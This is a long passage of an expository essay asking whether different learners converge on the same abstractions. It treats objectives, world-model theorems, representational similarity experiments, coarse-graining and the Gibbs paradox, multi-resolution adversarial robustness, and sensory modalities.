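Two learners can need different information from the same data. If one network learns only to sort photographs into beautiful and ugly ones and another learns to count the people in them, neither has much use for the property the other predicts. Everyone in this debate accepts that objectives shape the abstractions of narrow learners, but they disagree about whether objectives still matter once both learners are good at many tasks.

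### The pixel game

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood isolates the effect of the objective with a small game. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of cells, each black or white at random. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one cell at a time, and can flip the colour of the cell under it. The game ends after a million steps.

Harwood imagines two players that differ only in how they score. The first earns a point for every black cell in the top half and every white cell in the bottom half. The second earns a point for every black cell in the central 4-by-4 square and every white cell on the rim around it. Both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction for each cell. Harwood expects the first player to group the cells into top and bottom, and the second into centre and rim.

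We can calculate how much these abstractions have in common. For a cell picked at random, knowing its half is worth 1 bit, because each half has 18 cells. The centre has 16 cells and the rim has 20, so knowing which of them the cell is in is worth

$$-\tfrac{16}{36}\log_2\tfrac{16}{36}-\tfrac{20}{36}\log_2\tfrac{20}{36}\approx 0.991 \text{ bits}$$

Each half contains 8 centre cells and 10 rim cells, so knowing which half a cell is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the centre. The two abstractions therefore share zero bits of information, even though the players have the same data, senses and memory limits.

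A player that had to do well under both scoring rules would need to distinguish four groups of cells (top centre, top rim, bottom centre and bottom rim), which takes about 1.99 bits. If it had to be ready for any pattern of target colours, it would need to distinguish all 36 cells, which takes $\log_2 36 \approx 5.17$ bits.

Training on 14 random patterns is usually enough to make a player distinguish all 36 cells. Each pattern assigns black or white to every cell, so each cell has a 14-digit code, and the player can treat two cells alike only if their codes match. There is a 96% chance that all 36 codes are different. Two players who train on 14 patterns each, with none in common, will therefore usually need to draw exactly the same distinctions.

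Huh and colleagues use this reasoning for the first of their three pressures, the multitask scaling hypothesis. But the players only have to agree on the finest possible description of the board. There are more than 34 billion ways to divide 36 cells into two groups, and a player that knows its cell can work out which group it is in for any of them. The division into top and bottom halves has no special status among them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about low-dimensional summaries, so agreement on the full list of cells is not enough to support it.

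One commenter on Harwood's post objected that the game has no natural abstractions, because the halves and the rim come from the scoring rules, not the board. The theory of natural latents supports the objection. The colours are independent, so no part of the board carries information about any other part, and the natural latent is empty however we split the board.

A different board could give both players a reason to use the same summary. Suppose each half starts out in a single random colour, and a player can see only the cell under its cursor. A player who looks at one cell in the top half then knows the colours of the other 17. If steps were scarce, the centre-and-rim player would benefit from the concept "top half" even though its score doesn't depend on it. The commenter suggested that sharing a board could have a similar effect, because each player would have to predict what the other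 was about to flip. The first player would then need the concept "centre" as well.

The original game therefore shows that objectives determine which abstractions learners form when the environment has no useful summaries of its own, but it is much weaker evidence about environments that do have them.

### What an abstraction has to preserve

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, has a precise theory of how abstractions depend on tasks. It describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. A *state abstraction* sorts the states into groups, and the agent treats each group as a single state.

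Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five types of abstraction by what grouping states must preserve. A simplified version of the pixel game, without colours, illustrates them. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. It earns a point for every step it begins in the top half, and earlier points are worth slightly more. The table shows the smallest number of groups each type allows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

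| What the grouping preserves | Groups needed by the top-half agent | Is planning with it sure to work? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probability of moving to each group | 6, one for each row | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action, under any policy based on the groups | 6 | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action, if the agent then acts optimally | 5, because the top two rows merge | Yes |
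| A best action and its value | 4, because the top three rows merge | Yes |
| A best action only | 1, because "up" is never a mistake | No |

The guarantees in the last column come from Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The bottom row shows why planning can fail. The agent can behave perfectly by always moving up, but if it planned in a world with only one state, "up" and "down" would look equally good.

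Even the finest type of abstraction depends on the rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it as grouping two states only if they match in both rewards and transitions. The top-half agent therefore needs a model of the rows but can ignore the columns. An agent that earns points in the left half needs only the columns. Each can predict its own rewards perfectly any number of steps ahead, yet their models share no information about where the cursor is.

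An agent that earns points in the centre needs to distinguish all 36 cells, because each cell has its own combination of distances from the four sides of the central square. Each cell also determines the row, which is what the top-half agent tracks, so the two agents' models share $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. The labels "top half" and "centre" shared no information. Having to predict where moves lead can create agreement that the rewards alone would not, but the amount still depends on the rewards.

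Walsh and colleagues also describe how an agent could carry abstractions from old tasks to new ones. It keeps every feature that mattered in at least one old task. After the top-half and left-half tasks, it would keep both the row and the column, which together identify every cell. More tasks can only add features to this set, so agents with broad experience approach the same full description.

A full description is practical when there are 36 cells, but real environments have far too many states, and no two are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study groupings of states that are only nearly equivalent. These groupings still depend on the task, because how much a small difference between states matters depends on how much worse the agent would do if it ignored that difference. Abstractions may depend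 on the task even more in people and animals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that they usually have no fixed set of states to start from, and that how they represent their situation depends on the goals they are pursuing at the time.

### Why broad competence requires a model

So far, agents with more tasks have needed finer models because we chose tasks with that effect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result: any agent that is competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

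- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state eventually and another on the very next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
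- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Nothing here concerns the agent's design, training or internal workings. The proof recovers the model by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that moving "up" from a particular cell works with an unknown probability $p$, and otherwise the cursor stays put. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

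1. Move left first, then try "up" from that cell $n$ times and have it work at most $k$ times.
2. Move right first, then try "up" from that cell $n$ times and have it work more than $k$ times.

A competent agent chooses the likelier option, and its first move reveals the choice. When $k$ is small it goes right, and when $k$ is large it goes left. The switch happens near $k = pn$, so we can estimate $p$ without looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every state and action gives estimates $\hat P$ of all the transition probabilities $P$, with errors of at most

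$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth up to 101, our estimate of a transition probability whose true value is one half will be off by at most 0.075. If the agent does as well on goals of depth up to 10,001, the error will be at most 0.0075.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition happens one time in a thousand, the first agent's estimate could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Two agents could both meet the standard and still disagree widely about how likely rare events are. As in the example of the broken cable, such disagreements can stop natural latents from translating between agents.

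Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Its choices can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities. Looking further ahead forces the agent to learn how its environment works.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents always failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. It became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

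### What the theorem leaves open

In their argument for natural abstractions, Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. The theorem helps justify that assumption. If Alice and Bob are both competent at enough deep goals in the same environment, they must make nearly the same predictions about what each action will do, even if they trained on different tasks.

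But the theorem takes the states as given. We describe the goals using a list of states and get back probabilities for the same list. Two competent agents must therefore agree about the finest level of description, like the players who could tell all 36 cells apart. We can't tell from the theorem how either agent groups the states, or whether it groups them at all.

The proof also doesn't show how an agent stores its model. In a small enough environment, an agent could pass every test with an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. One could reconstruct the transition probabilities from this table, but no part of it would need to represent a cell or a row of the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

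Competent agents may even disagree about causes. Suppose each state includes two variables that change together, such as whether a lamp is on and whether the room is bright. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp lights the room or a light sensor in the room controls the lamp. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in this environment without knowing which variable causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent would need this causal knowledge to adapt when the environment changes.

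So the theorem supplies one premise of the translation theorem, that the agents agree on the observables, but not the premises about latents. Those depend on whether limited memory and computation push different agents towards the same summaries, and an experiment with 20 states can't show whether they do.

### Experiments on the number of tasks

Experiments with neural networks support the idea that broader training increases agreement. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those able to handle more tasks from a varied set were more alike. They also found that fine-tuning CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs, a narrower task than matching images with captions, lowered its agreement with language models.

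The 78 networks also differed in their data and design, so breadth may not have been the cause. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers trained networks on one, two or three of seven tasks and compared them with CKA. Networks trained on more tasks were more alike, even when the two networks being compared had no task in common. The single-task networks were highly accurate, so their lower similarity didn't come from a failure to learn. This is what we would expect from the players with separate sets of 14 patterns. However, the experiment didn't compare different architectures, and CKA doesn't distinguish agreement on a coarse summary from agreement on a detailed description.

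The number of tasks is only a rough guide to how much they constrain a learner. Huh and colleagues cite the "contravariance principle", which holds that easy goals have many solutions and difficult goals have few. In the original pixel game, a player with a million steps could wander at random, flip any wrong cell it came across, and almost certainly get a perfect score. With only 71 steps, just enough for 35 moves and 36 flips, it might need a route that never visits a cell twice, and would then have to track its position much more carefully, whichever scoring rule it had.

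### Experiments on the kind of objective

Image networks are useful for testing whether the objective affects which abstractions a network learns, because researchers train them in very different ways. Supervised networks learn to predict labels such as "goldfinch". Self-supervised networks learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of a picture or recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. Image–text networks such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions.

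Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 networks of these three kinds on 23 sets of images. They measured the CKA between every pair of networks on each set, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The correlation between the CKA values on two sets averaged 0.756, so the pattern of similarities mostly carried over, but far from perfectly.

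The objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Similarities between self-supervised networks carried over best, and those involving supervised networks carried over worst, especially when the other network was an image–text one. Consistency is separate from the degree of similarity, since the image–text networks were the most similar to one another but their similarities were not the most consistent.

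Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network to particular categories, making its features less useful for images outside them. If so, an image–text network and a supervised network might represent dogs similarly but not tissue samples. But the comparison can't fully separate the effects of objectives from those of data, because only image–text networks were trained on the largest datasets, and all the networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet were supervised.

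They also found that many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations on ImageNet, but on image sets with a single subject, such as flowers, accurate networks were always similar. One possible reason is that varied photographs offer several cues to the right answer. A network can recognise a boat from its shape or from the water around it, but there are fewer ways to tell two similar flowers apart. Having many categories to recognise therefore doesn't guarantee convergence.

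### Agreement on order but not on distance

A theorem by Shi and colleagues shows how two objectives could lead to only partial agreement. It concerns two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, which both teach a learner to place related inputs close together. In an idealised world with finitely many inputs, the two learners end up ranking all the distances between inputs in the same order as their data grow, but their distances differ. If $D$ is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, the spectral learner's squared distance is

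$$g_t(D) = 2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a setting called the temperature. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 4 become about 0.79 and 1.96. The second is eight times the first for one learner but only two and a half times for the other. Every input still has the same nearest neighbours, while CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners have.

This would explain why networks with different objectives might share neighbours but not overall geometry. The theorem's predictions held in simulations of the idealised world, but the learners needed a lot of data. With up to about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances between eight test inputs, but 94 did with 17 billion.

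Real image networks did not follow the theory. Shi and colleagues trained networks with the two objectives on 500,000 small images, and all 64 pairs failed the test even for shared neighbours. A stretching function like $g_t$ explained only about 15% of the differences that remained after a simple linear adjustment, so changing the objective did more than stretch the distances. The networks may have needed much more data or differed in ways that the idealised world does not include.

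Two learners can differ in geometry even when they have the same objective. If a network doubles a feature and halves that feature's output weight, its answers stay the same but its distances change. Shi and colleagues studied this in a simple network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. Without pressure to keep weights small, distances and neighbours never matched between networks with different random starting points, even with unlimited data. With that pressure, they matched reliably from about 4,000 examples. In both cases, the networks kept the same information about the inputs and differed only in how they arranged it. Larger image networks were less sensitive to the pressure, and all 96 pairs had matching neighbours at 250,000 images even without it.

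A difference in distances is therefore weak evidence of a difference in abstractions. A better test is *model stitching*, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple adjustable layer. If the combined network works well, the first network has provided the information the second needs in a form that is easy to convert. Huh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues used stitching and found that self-supervised networks align closely with supervised ones. Networks with different objectives can thus differ in geometry and still share a good deal of usable information.

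There are also theoretical reasons to expect this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites proofs that representations converge at the optimum of supervised, self-supervised and unsupervised objectives, provided that the data come from a suitable process. But real networks may not reach the optimum, and nobody knows whether real data come from such a process. Stitching is also limited as evidence, because it shows only that one network contains what another needs for a particular task. The first network could still contain many things that the second lacks.

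### The argument from general competence

Wentworth expects objectives to matter less as learners become more capable. In the exchange under Harwood's post, Harwood asked whether an agent with a very unusual goal, such as putting particular atoms in exact positions, would still use natural abstractions as a means to that end. Wentworth agreed that it would, because reasoning accurately without them takes far more resources. Another commenter compared natural abstractions to a small number of levers that control much of what happens in the long run. Agents with very different long-term goals would all want to control those levers, so they would need concepts for them.

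This argument has three steps:

1. Competence at a wide range of goals requires accurate predictions about the environment.
2. A real environment is too large to predict in full detail, so a competent agent must use summaries.
3. The summaries that are both cheap and accurate are the same for every such agent.

Richens and colleagues prove a version of the first step. The second is hard to dispute for an environment with $10^{22}$ molecules. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which the experiments on objectives barely test. It holds for a gas but fails for the pixel board, where no way of grouping the cells helps with prediction. Most things people have concepts for probably fall between these two cases. A forester and a bird may both need to know where the trees are, but the forester groups them by timber and the bird by nesting sites, and both groupings support accurate predictions.

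Wentworth can reply that a more capable forester would understand nesting sites too. That is plausible, but it makes the claim weaker than it first appears, because being able to learn a concept is different from already using it. For example, a player that can tell all 36 cells apart may never have grouped them into centre and rim.

Huh and colleagues also concede that their hypothesis does not cover special-purpose systems. A system that predicts protein structures may have very little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They add that the shortcuts such systems use will matter more if limits on energy and computing power slow the growth of general systems. Whether future AI systems have the general competence that the hypothesis requires may therefore depend on what is economical to build.

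Richens and colleagues define competence by a failure rate on goals of a stated depth. Both numbers come from behaviour alone, so the definition offers a way to check this condition independently. Someone would still have to choose the goals, and a list of only human tasks would favour learners with human abstractions.

The tests should also cover how the learners use their representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and that researchers may need to study convergence in relation to particular tasks. For example, two networks might both contain enough information to identify a nesting site, even if only one uses that information to make decisions.

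None of the experiments so far has produced the result that Wentworth said would falsify the hypothesis. The pixel players and the single-task networks are too narrow to test it, and the image networks recognise many things but don't pursue multi-step goals. A fair test would train two agents on separate sets of goals in the same environment until both do equally well on goals that neither has practised. The environment would have to be too large to model in full and allow several different summaries that predict about equally well with about the same resources. If the agents still settled on the same summaries, that would be the first direct support for the third step.

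## Checking the scale: whether abstractions depend on the resolution of observation

Learners with the same data and goals can still describe a system at different levels of detail. Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* lists similar scale as one condition for convergence, while Wentworth's gas example suggests that scale matters less. How far that example applies depends on what happens when an observer's resolution changes.

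### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means grouping a system's many fine states (microstates) into fewer coarse ones (macrostates). A row of ten coins has 1,024 possible arrangements of heads and tails. If we record only the number of heads, we get 11 groups of unequal size, since one arrangement has no heads and 252 have five. We could also group the arrangements by whether most coins are heads.

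Some groupings are better for prediction than others. Suppose that every second someone picks one of ten coins at random and turns it over. If there are seven heads, the number falls to six with probability 7/10 and rises to eight with probability 3/10, whichever coins they are. The current number of heads is therefore enough to give the probabilities for the next number. Knowing only that most coins are heads isn't enough to give the probability that most will be heads after the next turn, because six heads can fall to five, which is no longer a majority, while ten can only fall to nine.

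After fifty turns, almost nothing we knew about the starting arrangement helps us predict the current one. The exception is whether the number of heads was even or odd. Every turn changes this number by one, so it alternates between even and odd. Anyone who saw all ten coins at the start and knows the number of turns can still say which it is now.

An observer who can't see one of the coins loses this last piece of information too. They can't tell from the other nine whether the total is even, so their best summary for long-range prediction is empty. How the coins change determines which information lasts, but an observer also needs enough resolution to detect it.

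### Why resolution matters less for a gas

Collisions in a gas act like the random turning of the coins, leaving only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume useful for long-range forecasts. Under the Telephone Theorem, a general version of this idea listed in *The Plan*, information can travel far or last a long time only if it is approximately conserved.

A thermometer can measure the average energy of the gas well enough by touching only a tiny fraction of the molecules because average energy, unlike the evenness of the coins, is redundant across regions of the gas.

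Much more precise instruments barely extend a forecast of the molecules' motion. If each collision multiplies an error in the velocities by 100, an observer who measures the velocities to 20 more decimal places can follow the molecules through only ten more collisions. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, so the extra precision extends the forecast by a few billionths of a second. Observers with very different resolutions will therefore make the same long-range forecasts.

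One objection is that the natural summary of a gas depends on what the observer cares about. Knowing the pressure is almost no help if you only want to locate one particular molecule. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that nothing else you could have measured earlier would help more, because chaos has made the molecule's position unpredictable. But they accept that the natural summary therefore depends on what an observer can measure. Two observers who can detect different things could then have different natural summaries, even of a gas.

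### Two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described such a case while discussing a puzzle about entropy that goes back to J. Willard Gibbs in the 1870s. The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates it groups together:

$$S = k \ln W$$

Here $W$ is the number of microstates and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a partition separates equal amounts of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure. If we remove the partition, the gases mix, each molecule has twice as much room, and the entropy rises by

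$$\Delta S = nR\ln 2$$

where $n$ is the total number of moles and $R$ is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. The rise is the same however similar the two gases are, but it is zero if they are identical. This looks paradoxical, because it seems that the tiniest difference between the gases matters as much as a large one.

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Today's chemists treat argon as a single gas, and every prediction they can test comes out right. With whifnium, chemists in the next century can fill one container with pure A1 and another with pure A2.

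If one mole of each mixes at 300 K, today's chemists see no change and calculate the same entropy as before, while the later chemists calculate an increase of $2R\ln 2$, or about 11.5 J/K.

The later chemists can also get useful work out of the mixing. A piston made of whifnium lets A2 through but blocks A1. As the A1 expands from half the container to the whole of it, it pushes the piston and does work

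$$W_1 = \int_{V/2}^{V} P\,dV = RT\ln 2 \approx 1.73 \text{ kJ}$$

A second imaginary element, whafnium, blocks A2 and lets A1 through, so a piston made of it yields the same amount of work again. The total is about 3.5 kJ, which equals $T\Delta S$. The argon's energy doesn't change, because the work comes from heat that flows in from the surroundings.

To a chemist who doesn't know about the two kinds, this looks like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The argon seems to start and finish in the same state, yet heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. Jaynes concludes that the second law covers only what people can reliably achieve with the variables they have chosen to measure and control, and that an apparent violation is a sign that they have missed a variable. The later chemists could be fooled in the same way by someone who knew that A2 comes in two kinds,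 and so on without end.

McGlynn (2025) writes that the Gibbs paradox still causes trouble for students and teachers, and credits Jaynes with a logically consistent solution.

### What the argon case makes relative

The two generations of chemists could watch the same mixing, with every atom following the same path, and assign it different entropies without either being wrong. But the facts about the gas don't depend on what the chemists know. The atoms have the same positions and total energy for both generations, A2 dissolves in whifnium, and anyone with the right pistons can obtain the 3.5 kJ. Both generations also agree about temperature and pressure.

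The earlier and later chemists differ only in the set of variables they measure and control. Entropy depends on that set, and everyone who uses the same set should calculate the same value. The later chemists can ignore whifnium and go back to the old variables, and their predictions will still be right for experiments without whifnium.

This shows that Wentworth's list of energy, volume and number of molecules involves an implicit choice of variables. For the later chemists, the number of molecules is two numbers, one for each kind of argon, and collisions conserve both. So chaos determines only the best summary of the variables an observer already has.

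The two sets of abstractions here are at least compatible. The later chemists can recover the old description by adding their two numbers, though today's chemists can't work out the two numbers from their total. If someone used a whifnium piston in front of today's chemists, they could tell from the missing heat that their description was incomplete. If nobody ever does, they can't discover the difference, however intelligent they are, but it also won't affect anything they observe. Convergence here therefore depends on what learners can detect and control, which is a fairly mild condition for learners who can build instruments and experiment. However, if Jaynes is right that there are always more variables to find, two very capable learners could still have found different ones.

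Some critics of the convergence hypotheses point to another choice in the definition of entropy. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists must divide them into small cells to count microstates, and in classical physics the size of the cells is arbitrary. Cell size matters much less than the choice of variables. Dividing every cell into 1,000 smaller ones multiplies every count by 1,000, which adds the same amount, $k\ln 1000$, to every entropy. The differences between entropies, which determine how much work the chemists can get, stay the same.

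### Physics as a patchwork

The critics also argue more broadly that physics offers no single description of the world for learners to converge on. They see physics as a patchwork of theories, each with its own objects and laws, that work within certain ranges of sizes, speeds and energies. Textbooks often present one theory as a limit of another. For example, they describe ray optics, in which light travels in straight lines, as what wave optics becomes when the wavelength shrinks to zero. The critics reply that many of these limits are *singular*, meaning that something changes abruptly when the limit is reached.

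A simple equation shows what this means:

$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the solutions are about 0.999 and −1,001. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the first solution approaches 1 and the second goes to minus infinity. When $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, only the first remains, so someone who studied only that case would have no hint of the second.

Rainbows are a physical example. Rays of sunlight bunch together at a particular angle as they leave raindrops, and ray optics predicts infinite brightness there. Real light has a wavelength, so the brightness is finite, and faint extra bands sometimes appear just inside the main bow. Wave optics can explain these bands and ray optics can't, but physicists usually still use the rays as a framework for the explanation. The critics find something similar between quantum and classical mechanics. As quantum effects become small,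 interference patterns become finer rather than fainter, and disappear only when someone averages over them.

The critics conclude that a learner won't reach the concepts of one scale by steadily refining those of another. They therefore also doubt that pooling data from every scale would give a learner one unified picture.

Much of this could be true without preventing convergence. A capable learner can hold several models and use each one where it works, as physicists do. If two learners end up with the same set of models, used in the same places, they have converged. Singular limits describe how theories relate, while the convergence hypotheses are about whether learners agree. The argument weakens the Platonic hypothesis, which proposes a single shared representation, more than it weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis, which only requires learners to find the same summaries of each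 system.

No real rainbow is at the singular limit, either. A learner that understood wave optics and had enough computing power could predict the whole rainbow, including the extra bands. It might still find rays useful because they require much less computation. The patchwork argument is more convincing about learners confined to a single scale, which may have no reason to form the concepts that another scale requires.

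### Which details survive

Physicists can often explain why a coarse theory works even though it leaves out so much. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) calculated how much the details of a microscopic law matter as observations become coarser.

Their method measures how strongly the observations depend on the law's parameters, $\theta$. If $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability of observing $x$, the *Fisher information matrix* is

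$$g_{\mu\nu} = -\sum_x P_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial^2 \log P_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta^\mu\,\partial\theta^\nu}$$

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how precisely data can determine that combination. Machta and colleagues call a combination "stiff" if a small change in it noticeably alters the observations, and "sloppy" if such a change has little effect.

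They first studied particles hopping along a row of sites. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays where it is or moves to one of the six nearest sites. After one hop, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After more hops, three combinations of these parameters dominate: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and the diffusion constant (how quickly they spread out). The other combinations become progressively harder to measure.

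Two simple rules show how quickly the details drop out. Under the first, a particle always moves one site, left or right with equal probability. Under the second, it stays put three times out of four and otherwise jumps two sites, again left or right with equal probability. Both rules produce no drift and the same rate of spreading. This is roughly how many particles an observer would need to see before the evidence favoured the correct rule by about three to one:

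| Steps before looking | Typical distance travelled | Particles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 site | 1 |
| 100 | 10 sites | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 sites | 500 million |

After one step, the position of a single particle is enough to tell the rules apart, because only the first rule can move it by exactly one site. After 10,000 steps the rules are almost indistinguishable, so an observer who has the wrong one will still make excellent forecasts. As Machta and colleagues put it, you can't work out the bond angle of a water molecule by measuring diffusion, and you don't need to know it to understand how particles diffuse in water.

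Their second example was the Ising model of a magnet, a grid in which each site has a "spin" that points up or down. They used a 64-by-64 grid and 13 parameters, and set the temperature to the critical point, where the material is on the verge of becoming magnetic. As they hid more and more of the spins, two combinations of parameters remained almost as easy to measure as before, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field. The other combinations became steadily harder to measure.

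In the gas example, chaos makes the details of the gas's *state* irrelevant. Machta and colleagues show that the details of the *law* governing a system can also become irrelevant. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first state-space compression and the second parameter-space compression, and links the second to the way neural networks with different designs and starting points arrive at similar representations.

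Parameter-space compression makes convergence easier in one important respect. Two learners can both discover drift and diffusion even if they have different theories of how particles hop, or no theory at all. They can also observe at different scales, as long as both scales are far above that of a single hop. The same few quantities would dominate whether a learner looked after a thousand hops or a million.

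Machta and colleagues found no hierarchy of parameters in either model at the microscopic scale, and they trace the hierarchy seen at coarser scales to the ratio between the scale of observation and the microscopic scale. A learner that watches every hop could still benefit from the concept of diffusion if it had to make long-range forecasts, because using two numbers takes far less computation than simulating 10,000 hops. Whether it benefits depends on its task and available computing power, not only on what it can measure.

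The critics argue that even this kind of result depends on how physicists choose to coarsen the system. They're right that an arbitrary method can give a different summary. In the coin example, hiding a single coin removed the only lasting information. However, observers don't usually coarsen arbitrarily. Distance blurs neighbouring points together, and slow instruments average over time, whoever is observing. These common kinds of coarsening give learners a reason to agree even if they share no convention.

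It's less clear how far this extends beyond physics. Machta and colleagues report similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, chemical signalling in cells and an artificial neural network. But they note that many fields have no clear gap between a microscopic scale and the scale of observation, and so no systematic way to derive the coarse description from the fine one. Concepts like "tool" and "promise" probably have the same problem.

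### A classifier trained at several resolutions

Image classifiers can disagree with people because they respond to detail at a scale that people ignore. The apple that a classifier labels a toaster is an *adversarial example*, an image altered slightly to cause such a mistake. Kulveit's evidence that it helps to link different resolutions comes from an attempt to solve this problem.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) starts from the fact that the brain receives many versions of the same object rather than one sharp, still picture, because our eyes constantly jitter and most of our visual field is blurred. Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite evidence that adversarial images can partly fool people too, but only when people see them very briefly.

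They gave a classifier a similar variety of views. It received each small image as a stack of copies 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts, and changes in contrast and colour, and learned to classify the whole stack at once. They also combined predictions from several of the network's layers, using a voting rule designed to stop any one layer from dominating.

The researchers then gradually changed images until the classifier labelled them as something else, allowing each pixel to change by up to half of the full brightness range. With a standard classifier, such changes usually look like noise to people. Here, they included an edge that turned a pear into two apples, and a dark outline that turned a cloud into a mountain, with the cloud's white parts as snow. Starting from a plain grey square, the procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target.

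Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported that the classifier was very hard to fool with small changes, up to about 3% of the brightness range. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the original attacks had failed largely because the randomness and the voting rule made it hard to work out which changes would fool the classifier. They designed their attack on a version without the voting rule, averaging over the randomness, then used the resulting images against the full classifier. Its accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 14% on a test with 100 categories, and from 62% to 11% on one with ten.

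Some of these small changes made sense to people, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can respond to changes in ways people understand and still be easy to fool. But they think the multi-resolution method could help with interpreting models and generating images.

This weakens Kulveit's example but doesn't refute it. The classifier's categories became more intelligible, but small, well-chosen changes still made them diverge from human ones. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from using several resolutions, because the method added noise, shifts and voting too.

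Another of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments suggests that the extra training may not have been necessary to find human-like categories. They attacked ordinary classifiers with image changes made by adding together patterns at many resolutions, from 1 to 224 pixels across, with random shifts and noise. The altered images looked like the intended objects to people too. With a version of CLIP, they turned a painting of Isaac Newton into one of Albert Einstein, mainly by changing the face. Ordinary networks therefore seem to have learned many of the coarse features that people use. They may have a human-like concept of an apple and still misclassify an altered one because they also give weight to fine patterns that people overlook.

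## Checking the senses: what learners with different modalities can have in common

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in the early twentieth century that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. His most famous example is the tick. A female tick waits on a twig and drops when she smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin. If she lands on something warm, she crawls to a patch with little hair and starts to feed. Her world consists mostly of that smell, warmth and the feel of skin, rather than the colours and birdsong of the forest around her.

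If every learner's world were this separate, learners with different senses would have few abstractions in common. But a tick learns very little, so its example doesn't show whether *capable* learners would also share so few. A person and a bat can both find a tree, one by sight and the other by echo. How much they can agree about the tree depends first on how much of the same information reaches them both.

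### Shared, unique and joint information

Suppose Alice records a thunderstorm with a camera and Bob records it with a microphone. The camera registers the flash and the microphone registers the thunder, so Alice and Bob can both tell that lightning has struck. This is *shared* information. The shape of the bolt is *unique* to the camera, and the pitch of the rumble is unique to the microphone. The distance to the lightning is *joint* information. Estimating it well requires both recordings, because it depends on the delay between the flash and the thunder, which is about three seconds per kilometre.

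Joint information can be the largest of the three kinds. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) estimates that, in a collection of television clips used to train sarcasm detectors, the picture and the sound had 0.20 units of joint information about whether a speaker was being sarcastic, 0.14 units of shared information, and no more than 0.02 units unique to either. The high joint figure is plausible, since people often show sarcasm through a mismatch between face and voice.

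Only shared information lets Alice and Bob agree about a particular storm. If Alice computes her representation $R_A$ from her recording $X_A$ alone, and Bob computes $R_B$ from $X_B$ alone, then

$$I(R_A; R_B) \le I(X_A; X_B)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Processing a recording can lose information but can't add any, so their representations can't have more in common than their recordings did. Joint information doesn't help, because neither of them has it until they pool their data.

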